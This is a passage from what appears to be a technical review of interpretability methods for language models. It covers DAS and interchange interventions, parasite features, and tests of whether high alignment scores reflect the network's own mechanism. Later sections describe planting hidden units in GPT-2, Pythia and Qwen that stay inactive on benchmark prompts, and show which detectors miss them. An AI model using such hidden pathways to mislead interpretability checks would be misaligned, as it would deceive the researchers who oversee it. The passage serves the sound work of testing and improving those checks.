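| The direction of Δ, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between Δ and w, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction perpendicular to that, (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The best direction scores higher because swapping it also moves the state 0.354 along the second coordinate, where base and source have the same value. Swapping the perpendicular direction moves the state back by the same amount, so its negative effect isn't evidence of a separate mechanism that opposes the change. The variable lies entirely on the first coordinate, and swapping that coordinate gives exactly 1, so the best direction's higher score doesn't mean that it isolates the variable more cleanly.

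If w is (0,1) instead, the output doesn't depend on the only coordinate that changes, so copying the whole state has no effect. But patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the state by (0.5, 0.5), which raises z by 0.5. This direction is the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction described in the previous section.

The possible excess depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. For a direction at an angle φ from Δ toward w,

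e(d) = |w||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½|w||Δ| [cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)].

This is largest when φ = θ/2, because the last cosine is then 1. The effect of the whole state is |w||Δ| cos θ, so

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole state = ½(1 + 1/cos θ).

The ratio is 1.21 at 45°, 1.5 at 60° and 3.38 at 80°. The same ratio applies to an average over many pairs if their gradients share one direction and Δ is replaced by the mean change of the state, weighted by the size of each pair's gradient.

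If the gradients don't share a direction, patching one direction may not match the effect of copying the whole state. Suppose w and Δ are both (1,0) for one pair and both (0,1) for another. Copying the whole state then has a mean effect of 1, while patching any one direction has a mean effect of ½.

### What the training objective rewards

DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the expected answer becomes more likely. If there are only two possible answers and copying the whole state raises z, the logit of the source's answer minus that of the other answer, to 2, the source's answer has a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.127. A direction that raises z to 6 makes the probability 99.8% and cuts the loss to 0.002, so gradient descent moves toward that direction. With squared distance from 2 as the objective, the loss would instead be 0 at z = 2 and 16 at z = 6.

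Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective effect-seeking if it keeps rewarding a larger effect, and target-aimed if it is lowest at a chosen effect. Many older methods don't use the effect at all, such as the one that takes the difference between the average states of two classes as its direction. If every pair changes the state along the same line, patching along this direction has the same first-order effect as patching the whole state.

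To test whether the objective causes the excess, they changed only the objective and kept the same starting directions. They began at the readout, the last layer's state at the last token, from which the model computes its prediction. The input can affect the prediction only through this state. Copying all of it therefore has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, which they call the total effect, T. The experiment covered 90 tasks and fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, giving 1,168 usable combinations:

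| Training objective | Effect of the learned direction at the readout |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the source's answer | 1.64 to 3.00 times T (medians of the fourteen models) |
| Match the source run's full next-token distribution | 0.91 to 1.06 times T (medians of the fourteen models) |
| Squared error aimed at each pair's total effect | Within 3.0% of T (median over all combinations) |

Training with cross-entropy produced an effect above T in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations. The formula for the ratio also worked well on tasks with only two possible answers. In the thirteen models that don't cap their output scores, the median angle was 79.7°. At that angle, patching a single direction can have up to about 3.3 times the effect of patching the whole state. We can predict the largest effect from the angle without training a direction, and the median prediction for each model was within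 2.1% to 5.6% of the largest effect found by direct search.

The effect of the whole state could also be too small if a second feature works against the first. In some of the original pairs, the subject's noun changed along with its number, as in "senators" and "minister". When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, training with cross-entropy still gave medians of 1.20 to 2.14 times T, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs.

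Testing on held-out data can reveal a direction that works only on the training inputs, but it didn't remove this excess either. On new sentence templates for the task of choosing between two names, cross-entropy exceeded T in all 13 cases. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction, mainly because no single direction exceeded T by a clear margin there.

The clearest exceptions support the explanation. In one set of grammar tasks, the base's answer was always "ever", and the models gave it a probability of less than 1%. Lowering that probability further would raise z a lot but barely reduce cross-entropy. Training with cross-entropy produced effects well below the largest possible on these tasks, and in 27 of 112 cases the effect didn't exceed T.

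### Excess effects inside the network

At most sites inside a network, copying the whole state transfers only part of the total effect (T), so the evaluator has to measure how much. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this at 18,221 sites in six models with up to about a billion parameters. Each site was the last token of one part of the sentence, at one layer. At 16,489 of these sites (90%), directions trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state, with a median excess of 0.14 T.

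At some sites the difference is much larger. In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B completes a movie review in which an adjective and a verb, such as "sweet" and "cherished", carry the sentiment. At the verb in layer 10, copying the whole state has an effect of 0.09 T, while swapping the learned direction has one of 0.86 T.

Much of this excess comes from changes in attention, the weights that determine how much information one token takes from another. A learned direction can make the last token attend more strongly to the patched site, even where copying the whole state wouldn't. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their base-run values, the effect at the verb fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. Across all sites, this removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of copying whole states.

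Attention is also the main reason the first-order theory is less reliable here. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction had a larger effect than the theory predicts for any direction. The comparison with the whole state doesn't depend on the theory, because both effects are measured by running the network.

Inside the network, changing the objective also removed most of the excess, but only when the target was the effect of patching the site's whole state. When the squared error was measured against the total effect T instead, trained subspaces still overshot the whole-state effect by a median of 0.09 T, because most sites carry only part of the total effect.

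The effect depends heavily on the choice of direction, even among directions that need no training. The difference between class averages had 0.88 times the summed effect of the whole states, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. A direction can therefore exceed the summed effect of the whole states without training, but training to increase the effect favors such directions.

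A site could also matter only in combination with another, so copying it alone would understate its role. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measured what each site adds when copied together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and used the larger of the two effects. At 4,300 sites, this larger effect was not significantly positive, but the effect of the learned direction was. The median learned effect at these sites was small, at 0.04 T, but about one in ten was above 0.43 T. An evaluator who looked only at DAS could wrongly conclude that the network uses these sites.

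### A published ranking of methods

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts, ranks methods on 29 grammatical tasks by how much their swaps change the log odds. DAS ranked first, and CausalGym concludes that the method consistently finds the features with the strongest causal effect. The published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching, a baseline in the benchmark.

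Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examined these results and found that the released code swaps the token positions of base and source, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-state patching for every task and model size, while the other methods beat it in only 76 of 600 entries. With the error corrected, probes and differences of averages rose to about the level of whole-state patching on the 19 tasks, but DAS still scored higher than every other method at each of the five model sizes they re-ran.

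Tanyel and Ayvaz tested six models and found that DAS's lead in the ranking doesn't come from finding better sites. If it did, copying the whole state at those sites should also have a large effect, but it didn't. DAS exceeded whole-state patching at its own best sites by 1.02 to 1.08 times its lead in the ranking, so this excess accounts for the entire lead.

CausalGym's control also suggests that trained subspaces score higher than the mechanism warrants. CausalGym takes each method's score on a task and subtracts its score on a version of that task with arbitrary labels. After this subtraction, DAS did no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of the nine model sizes.

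Some published scores above the whole-state value are not reliable evidence that a subspace outperforms the whole state. Curt Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that copying one learned sentiment direction restored 109.8% of the logit difference at a site where copying the whole state restores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, but their 95% interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%.

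### When IIA hides the excess

IIA measures only whether a swap produces the expected answer, so it can miss differences in effect size. On the tasks above, a swap succeeds if z is above 0. Suppose that on one pair, copying the whole state raises z from −3 to 1 and swapping a learned direction raises it to 5, so both succeed. On another pair, copying the whole state raises z only to −0.5 and swapping the learned direction raises it to 2, so only the learned direction succeeds. If the swaps are made at the readout, the network also gives the wrong answer when it runs on the second pair's source input, because copying the whole state there reproduces that run's output.

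An excess therefore increases IIA where the network's own effect falls short, but it can't be detected from IIA once both interventions succeed on every pair. Of the 1,103 readout cases in which cross-entropy exceeded T, the learned direction was significantly more accurate than the whole state in 555, and both scored 100% in 317. Two alignments with the same IIA can differ greatly in how much they rely on the network's ordinary computation.

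This comparison with whole-state patching needs pairs whose expected answer is the source's own, so an evaluator could restrict it to that subset. In many of the pairs from earlier sections, such as those that differ in both the answer's position and the option letters, the expected answer is not the source's, and copying the whole state should fail. DAS's lead over whole-state patching on MIB's answer-position variable is therefore not in itself a sign that its score is inflated.

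### A check to report with a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no training and transfers everything the network has computed at the site. Their check has three steps:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, and give a confidence interval. At the readout, this effect is T.
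2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the learned effect is clearly positive but the whole-state effect isn't, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the swap with attention held fixed. The results for the movie review are below, in multiples of T. The whole-state values follow step 1, so the value for "cherished" is slightly higher than the 0.09 T from copying that state alone.

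| Site | Whole state | Learned direction | Ratio | Learned direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.05 | None | 0.01 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The learned direction is close to the reference at "sweet" in layer 8, but far above it at the verb. At the readout, holding attention fixed makes no difference because no attention layer follows. In the first row, the reference may include effects that the site has only in combination with other tokens, so the ratio of 0.62 isn't evidence against the direction.

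The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. It measures the size of an effect but does not show how the effect arises. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction through the dormant unit has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so its ratio is 1 and it passes the check. The reference can also miss an effect that the network produces only through three or more parts of the sentence together.

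### Linking directions that have nothing to do with each other

A rotation has to add the change along the same direction in which it measures the difference between source and base. Other invertible linear maps don't. If the evaluator swaps the first coordinate of such a map, the patched state is

h_b + (r·(h_s − h_b)) q,

where r is the first row of the map's matrix and q is the first column of its inverse. For a rotation, q equals r. For any other invertible map, the only requirement is r·q = 1. So r can measure one property of the input while q changes another, and by a larger amount.

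*Parasite Features* uses the term "parasite feature" for an apparent variable that a map creates in this way. A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two classes, with a causally unrelated steering direction, which controls the output. The paper's first example is a deliberately absurd grammar rule in which the subject's gender determines the verb's number. The verb should be "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". No competent model of English follows this rule, but such a model may well have a direction that separates men from women and another that shifts its prediction between singular and plural verbs.

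The paper's theorem states when a linear map can connect the two. It uses five quantities:

- a is a distance from zero that every state exceeds along the discriminative direction, with the two classes on opposite sides.
- s is the largest difference within a class along that direction.
- t is the threshold for steering. The output takes one form when the steering coordinate is above t, and the other when it is below −t.
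- m is the largest size of the steering coordinate on natural inputs.
- g is the smallest distance between a natural state's steering coordinate and either threshold.

Suppose the map moves the state k units along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. A swap between classes must cross the right threshold from any starting point, which it does if 2ak is larger than m + t. A swap within a class must not cross a threshold, so sk has to be smaller than g. A suitable k exists if

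g/s > (m + t)/(2a).

The two directions also must not be parallel. With a = 1, s = 0.1, t = 1, m = 0.5 and g = 0.5, any k between 0.75 and 5 works. With k = 1, a swap between a man and a woman moves the steering coordinate by more than 2, which is enough to take it from −0.5 past 1. All of these conditions can hold even if gender does not influence the verb.

The proof also implicitly requires the network to give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, because swapping activations between identical inputs leaves the output unchanged under any map. A model that solves addition meets this requirement, but a model that continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is" does not, because that answer doesn't follow the absurd rule. The gender experiment can therefore show that swapping gender controls the verb, but not that the whole algorithm fits the network.

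A rotation can also create parasite features, but under stricter conditions. It can't amplify the difference between classes, so a must be larger than m + t. The example above fails this condition, since 1 is less than 1.5. The spreads within a class along the two directions must also add up to less than 2g.

### Gender, verbs and carries

Each map in the experiments rotates the full state and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, which makes it slightly more general than a rotation. The evaluator swaps the first of these two coordinates. According to the paper, no other known work uses exactly this kind of map, so the results don't carry over directly to published DAS scores.

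On the gender task, the more flexible maps gave larger effects than rotations in Pythia-1B. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation multiplied the odds of the expected verb form by about 8, and the best of the more flexible maps by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached a factor of about 12. So a rotation can produce a sizeable effect for a rule that the model doesn't follow.

The two coordinates also provide a way to recognize the problem. The paper reports how Pythia-1B's output changed when prompts were moved to points all over this plane. Gender separated the prompts along one diagonal, and the model switched between singular and plural verbs along the other. In contrast, when the same test was run on real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects were already in the regions that produce their own verb forms.

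The second case, the carry in two-digit addition, is harder to dismiss in advance because the carry is a plausible variable and MIB includes it. Llama-3.1-8B solves more than 99% of these sums, but rotations do not reliably align the carry. The more flexible maps do, so an evaluator could easily conclude that these maps have found the variable.

*Parasite Features* tested this by removing the two-dimensional subspace at layer 20, where the alignment worked best. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. The drop is slightly larger than the variation between random subspaces, but much smaller than we would expect if the subspace held the carry, which nearly half of all sums need. The test isn't conclusive, as the paper acknowledges, because later parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

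Swapping the carry should change the answer by 10. In a more convincing test, the paper trained maps to change it by each number from 1 to 9 instead. Each map succeeded on at least 96.6% of test pairs. There is no reason for an adder to contain a variable that adds 7 when the ones digits produce a carry. Since the method works just as well for these invented variables, its success with 10 is poor evidence that it found the carry. The model may still represent the carry elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

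### How parasite features differ from dormant pathways

In the mixtures that Makelov and colleagues described, later computation ignores one direction, and the other barely varies across natural inputs. A parasite feature doesn't have to meet either condition. For example, a model can use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and the direction for verb number can vary naturally between sentences. The two directions also don't need to be perpendicular.

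This makes parasite features harder to detect by looking for off-distribution activations. Moving the state for "The woman next to the counter" along the number direction may produce a state similar to those for plural subjects. The network may reach such states when it processes other sentences, though not this one.

Comparison with whole-state patching should still expose the inflated score in the gender example. Copying the full state of "woman" into a sentence about a man wouldn't make a competent model produce a plural verb, so the reference accuracy would be close to zero. The comparison is less useful for the carry example. With base 27 + 64 and source 18 + 11, the expected answer is 81 because the source has no carry, but copying the whole state would favor the source's own sum, 29.

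The weakest part of the definition is "causally unrelated". *Parasite Features* gives two conditions, either of which should usually be enough for two directions to count as causally unrelated: they concern unrelated features of the data, or moving along one doesn't change the effect of the other. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition in English. A carry and a change of 10 in the answer don't, because addition connects them, so the argument in that case has to rely on the shape of the plane, the removal experiment and the maps for other numbers.

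### With no limit on the map, any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed the restriction to linear maps altogether. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different states.
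3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one state that produces it.
4. The network has enough activations, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The three-bit network shows why such maps exist. Its outputs also fit the algorithm (a OR c) AND (b OR c), although it never computes a OR c. Suppose the activations in its first layer can take any real values. The eight inputs give eight different states, and a map can describe each state by two labels that both identify the input. If the first label stands for a OR c, swapping it between every pair of base and source inputs gives 64 combinations of labels.

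Eight of these combinations belong to unpatched states, so the map has to return those states. The other 56 never occur on ordinary inputs, and the map can send each one to any unused state that gives the predicted output. The resulting map is little more than a table of the right answers, but it is invertible and its IIA is 1.

The example also shows why some of the assumptions are needed. The second layer gives (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) the same state, although a OR c differs between them, so no map could work at that layer. If the network gave the wrong answer on an ordinary input, the map couldn't correct the eight fixed combinations. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable for practical networks. They prove that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, almost surely meet the second assumption before training if activations are exact real numbers.

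A proof that a map exists doesn't show that gradient descent can find it, so they trained maps made from invertible neural networks. They first used the task of comparing two pairs of objects again. With linear maps, IIA for the two equality relations fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where the variables were. The most complex maps exceeded 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

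The second experiment tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task of choosing the name that appears only once. The high-level variable was the order of the names. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learn this task. Yet the alignment was perfect for randomly initialized models of every size, which can't do the task at all, so the right answers must come from the trained map.

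These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They also come from test inputs that weren't used to train the maps. Scoring well on held-out data of the same kind therefore doesn't guarantee that an alignment describes the network, although Sutter and colleagues stress that their proof doesn't cover generalization to unseen inputs.

Even with non-linear maps, accuracy stayed near 50% for a high-level model that stores the identity of the first object. Further experiments suggested that the maps weren't complex enough, since the network's states do seem to contain this information. In practice, then, the map's complexity limits which algorithms an evaluator can fit.

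Evaluators have a reason to prefer simple maps, because a complex map can score well even when the model can't do the task. Pythia-410M begins to solve the name task after about 3,000 training steps, but a non-linear map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step. The linear map's IIA roughly tracked the model's own accuracy and approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

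But a restriction to linear maps can hide variables that exist in the network. Linear subspaces for single positions failed completely in the smallest recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied, even though these networks had learned to repeat the sequences. A more complex map may be necessary to find a variable, but it can also create one that wasn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex the map should be. Choosing a map means assuming something about how networks store information, and IIA can't test that assumption because a more complex map usually scores higher whether or not it is true.

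## Testing whether a high score reflects the network's own mechanism

In the three-unit network, swapping the direction (1,1,0)/√2 and swapping h3 both give an IIA of 1, although only h3 carries the input to the output on ordinary inputs. An evaluator who finds a high-scoring subspace in a language model therefore needs other evidence that the network uses it. There are six tests to run, starting with the simplest:

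1. Remove the part of the subspace that later computation ignores, and patch again.
2. Compare how much the ignored part and the remaining part vary over natural inputs.
3. Copy the whole state of the component that contains the subspace.
4. Ablate the subspace, which means overwriting it so that it no longer carries information about the current input, and check whether the network can still do the task.
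5. Move the state to many points across the subspace and record the output at each.
6. Repeat the patch while holding later activations within the ranges they have on natural inputs.

The table shows the effects of several of these in the three-unit network with base 1 and source 5. The ordinary output is 1. As before, h1 and h2 form one component, and h3 is a connection that bypasses it.

| What the evaluator does | Output for (1,1,0)/√2 | Output for h3 |
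|---|---|---|
| Swap the direction | 5 | 5 |
| Remove the ignored part, then swap | 1 | 5 |
| Copy the whole component | 1 | 5 |
| Set the direction to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set the whole component to zero | 1 | 0 |

The swap and the ablation of a single direction can't tell the two apart, but the other three interventions can.

### Splitting the direction

To test whether a patch in GPT-2's MLP depended on variation that later layers never read, Makelov and colleagues removed that variation from the patched direction. This test requires knowing what later layers ignore. For an MLP this follows from the output matrix, but every direction in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 is read by at least one later component. There, they counted a direction as ignored if the three name mover heads don't read it. A random direction would have about half its length in the part that these heads read. The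 direction that DAS learned has 91% of its length there, and the one computed from the heads' attention has 98%. This is good evidence for both directions, but it relies on earlier work that identified the right heads.

For the second test, let v be the learned direction and Δ the source state minus the base state. The swap uses v·Δ, which adds the difference along the part of v that the output ignores to the difference along the rest of v. For (1,1,0)/√2, the whole difference comes from h1, which the output ignores. A large ignored share suggests a dormant pathway but doesn't prove there is one, because genuine representations can also have a large ignored share. Neither test detects a parasite feature if later layers use both of the directions it connects and both vary naturally.

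### Copying the whole component

Whole-state patching is informative only if the patched component is narrow enough that the network's own mechanism could bypass it. In the example, copying all three hidden units gives 5, the same as the misleading swap. Similarly, Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying every token's state in one layer of a language model between inputs of equal length has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, whichever layer the evaluator chooses.

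If the patched component is too narrow, copying its activations may not change the answer even though the network uses it, as with single attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2.

### Removing the subspace

Removing a subspace that the network needs should damage performance, but damage doesn't prove that the network needed it. On input x, setting the component along (1,1,0)/√2 to zero turns the state (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output falls from x to 0. The ablation moves h2 away from its usual value of 0, just as the swap did.

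*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) ablates a DAS subspace by replacing its coordinates with those of randomly chosen test examples, and compares the damage with that from ablating a random subspace of the same size. This avoids unnatural values within the subspace. But the replacement is itself an interchange intervention with a random source, so it can activate the same dormant pathway as the original swap. In the three-unit network, it changes the output to the random example's value. The random subspace controls for the damage that any ablation of that size would do, but not for the effect of activating the dormant pathway.

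A better test is to remove a larger subspace that contains both parts of the direction. Setting both h1 and h2 to zero leaves the output at x, so the network can produce this output without either one.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives another reason not to ablate only one direction, which is that the network may hold the same information in others. It collects directions until a newly trained linear probe can no longer read the variable, then removes all of them from the running model. In nine of ten cases, this caused a relative loss of 0.78 to 0.98, while removing random subspaces of the same size caused at most 0.039. In the remaining case, removing 23 directions left a new probe for parity (whether a count is odd or even) at 51.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The model still performed as well as before, so it didn't need parity at that layer in the form that a probe could easily read.

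This procedure is harder to complete in larger models. In fine-tuned pretrained models, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases within the limit on the number of directions removed. If a model still works after an incomplete removal, it may be using the remaining information. Even a complete removal can be inconclusive, as with the carry in Llama, because later layers may compensate.

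### Mapping outputs across the subspace

Mapping shows where natural states lie in a subspace and which output the network gives at each point. In the three-unit network, if the evaluator holds h3 at 1 and varies h1 and h2, the output is 2·h2 + 1. All natural states have h2 = 0, so moving between natural positions in this plane leaves the output at 1. The swap works only because it moves the state away from those positions. The maps of gender and verb number in *Parasite Features* showed a similar mismatch.

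The map must include both parts of the direction. If we intervene only along (1,1,0)/√2, setting the coordinate to its value on any input x′ makes the network output x′, as we would expect from a real variable.

A smooth curve can also be uninformative. The library *reward-lens* adds different amounts of a concept direction to the internal state of a reward model, which scores the responses of language models, and plots the change in the score. For the Skywork model, the curves for six concepts were nearly straight. But the library adds directions at the final layer by default, where little more than a linear output head follows, so almost any direction would give a nearly straight line. The published slopes fit this explanation, since for all six concepts the slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine similarity between the concept direction and the output weights. The straight line for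 the concept of agreement may therefore be weak evidence that the model represents agreement as a linear direction, although the paper takes it as a strong sign.

### Planting pathways whose role is known

Nobody knows which successful patches in a real network work through its ordinary mechanism, so it is hard to measure how often these tests are wrong. Liu and Chen solved this problem by adding their own dormant pathways to trained models. They used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

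The models did two tasks. In the gender task, they continued a sentence like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, they continued a phrase like "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". Liu and Chen kept only prompts that the model answered correctly by a clear margin. The base and source prompts always had different answers, so leaving the activations unchanged would score 0.

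They planted each pathway as follows:

1. Choose an MLP two or four layers after the patched site, and a direction r in its input at the last token.
2. Calculate r·x for every benchmark prompt, where x is the MLP's input, and set a threshold b slightly above the largest value.
3. Add a unit that computes ReLU(r·x − b), which is 0 on every benchmark prompt.
4. Connect the unit to the output, so that exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation changes the difference between the two answers' scores by about 3.

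The unit u in the two-state network worked the same way. Each modified model has 24 planted units, half of which respond to directions that vary a lot on natural inputs and half to directions that barely vary. The units are certain to be inactive only on the benchmark prompts, so they could become active on other text.

Liu and Chen built four families of pathway, which differ in how the units affect the output:

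| Family | Where the planted signal goes | Does any single unit leave its natural range? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Directly toward the output score of an answer or another token | Yes, the planted unit |
| Hijack | Into one existing neuron with a large effect on the answer | Yes |
| Distributed | Into 64 existing neurons | Yes |
| In-range | Into 128 existing neurons, each limited to its natural range | No, only their combination is unusual |

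The silent, hijack and distributed families are "unit-visible", because an evaluator can detect them by looking at one unit at a time.

Switching the planted units off shows exactly how much a patch depended on them. Let D be the score of one answer minus the score of the other after the patch, and let D_off be the same difference with the pathways off. A patch is pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the margin:

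sign(D) × (D − D_off) > |D| / 2.

A wrong-mechanism success is a patch that gives the expected answer only while the pathways are on. Suppose the expected answer requires a positive D, and the patch gives D = 3. If D_off is 1, the pathways supply 2 of the 3 points, so the patch is pathway-dominated, but it would still succeed without them. If D_off is −1, the patch would fail without the pathways, so it is both pathway-dominated and a wrong-mechanism success.

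### Restricting later activity to its natural range

The detector that Liu and Chen propose, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), doesn't use these labels. It needs only natural prompts and the model:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer. The range runs from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
2. Perform the patch and note which answer the model gives.
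3. Perform it again, but clamp every later neuron to its range on natural runs with that answer. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped results of the one before.
4. Measure how much of the margin disappears, and divide it by the typical margin on natural prompts.

With D_c for the score difference after clamping, this gives

HPC = max(0, sign(D) × (D − D_c)) / median natural |D|.

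For example, the two-state network that reads h2 outputs 1 if h2 − 3u is positive. Copying h1 from (−1,−1) into (1,1) activates u and lowers this quantity from 1 to −2, so the output becomes 0, as the wrong alignment predicts. Clamping u to its natural value of 0 returns the quantity to 1 and restores the original output. The patch lowers the margin by 3, and the natural margin is 1, so HPC is 3. A patch that moves the state only along ignored directions has an HPC of 0, since it doesn't change any later activation.

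Liu and Chen also tested a version with local projection. Before clamping each layer, this version projects the activations onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural states with the same answer. The projection can also remove an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary on their own.

HPC doesn't detect every dormant pathway. The three-unit network has no units after the patched layer to clamp, so the misleading direction has an HPC of 0. In language models, HPC clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention heads, such as the name movers in GPT-2.

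### Distance at the site is a poor guide

Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, site and pathway. The interventions included whole-state patches, mean-difference patches and DAS swaps, some at up to four times the normal size. Most of the comparisons below use only interventions that gave the expected answer, because an evaluator would count those as evidence.

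They measured each detector by its AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range over the four models and both tasks:

| Detector | Unit-visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
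| Distance from a surface fitted to nearby natural states (local PCA) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for natural spread | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| The practical test of Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the gender task, the nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer when the state moves only slightly, while a genuine success often needs a larger movement. An evaluator can't solve this by treating short distances as a sign of the wrong mechanism, because the relationship differs between models. On agreement in the Pythia models, the same distances had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.62.

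Distance is more useful for finding pathway-dominated cases when failed interventions are included; the local-PCA distance then had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84. But an evaluator already knows which patches failed and needs to find the pathway-dominated cases among those that succeeded.

The results are evidence against the rule in *reward-lens*, which classifies a patch by its Mahalanobis distance and the size of its effect. Every patch that reverses the model's preference has a large effect, so the classification of successful patches depends on distance alone. The library's reliability score has the same weakness, because it is the share of patched components that the rule doesn't classify as pernicious. Liu and Chen tested Mahalanobis distance on other models and computed it differently, so their AUROCs aren't direct estimates of the library's accuracy.

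HPC did much better on unit-visible pathways, partly because of how the labels are defined. Liu and Chen define them by switching the planted units off, and for the silent family, clamping those units to 0 is almost the same operation. They treat the unit-visible families as a sanity check and the in-range family as the informative test. On the in-range family, HPC with clamping alone had an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Local projection raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 on the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but the gender task stayed close to chance in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57).

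Even the unit-visible figures need some caution, because they are averages that weight every configuration with at least five wrong-mechanism successes equally. For the gender task in GPT-2, pooling the interventions instead lowers HPC's AUROC from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. Results for individual configurations are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

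### DAS finds the planted pathways

Liu and Chen next trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. The table gives the success rate, which here is an IIA on output-changing pairs, and the share of successes that were pathway-dominated. The ranges cover the three unit-visible families:

| Model | Gender: success rate | Gender: pathway-dominated | Agreement: success rate | Agreement: pathway-dominated |
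|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 87–91% | 90–95% | 62–69% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 70–78% | 81–91% | 72–76% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 70–85% | 86–97% | 67–72% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33–39% | 95–100% | 30–38% | 47–76% |

DAS almost always used the planted pathways on the gender task. It rarely used them on agreement in GPT-2, probably because the model's own signal was strong enough, though it used them more often in the larger models.

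DAS also scored higher when it relied on the wrong mechanism. On the gender task in GPT-2, its success rate was 87% to 91% with unit-visible pathways and 68% with in-range ones, which it used much less. Choosing between these alignments by IIA would have favored the ones that relied on planted pathways.

These percentages don't show how common dormant pathways are in ordinary models. Liu and Chen chose how strongly the planted units affect the answer, and DAS would have been less likely to use weaker units. The experiment shows that DAS will often use a dormant pathway if it is easier to use than the network's own mechanism.

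They also trained a restricted version of DAS that couldn't use the direction DAS had learned in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which natural states vary most. If the genuine signal lies in these excluded directions, any success must come from elsewhere. On the gender task in GPT-2, restricted DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of pairs with unit-visible pathways, and all of these successes were pathway-dominated. On agreement in the Pythia models, only 20% to 51% of successes were pathway-dominated, so the genuine signal probably extended beyond the excluded directions.

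### Penalizing unnatural activity during training

Liu and Chen tested in GPT-2 whether changing the training objective would stop DAS from using the planted pathways. They added a penalty for how far later MLP activations are from the surface that natural activations occupy when the model gives the expected answer. The counterfactual latent loss instead compares the patched state itself with natural states.

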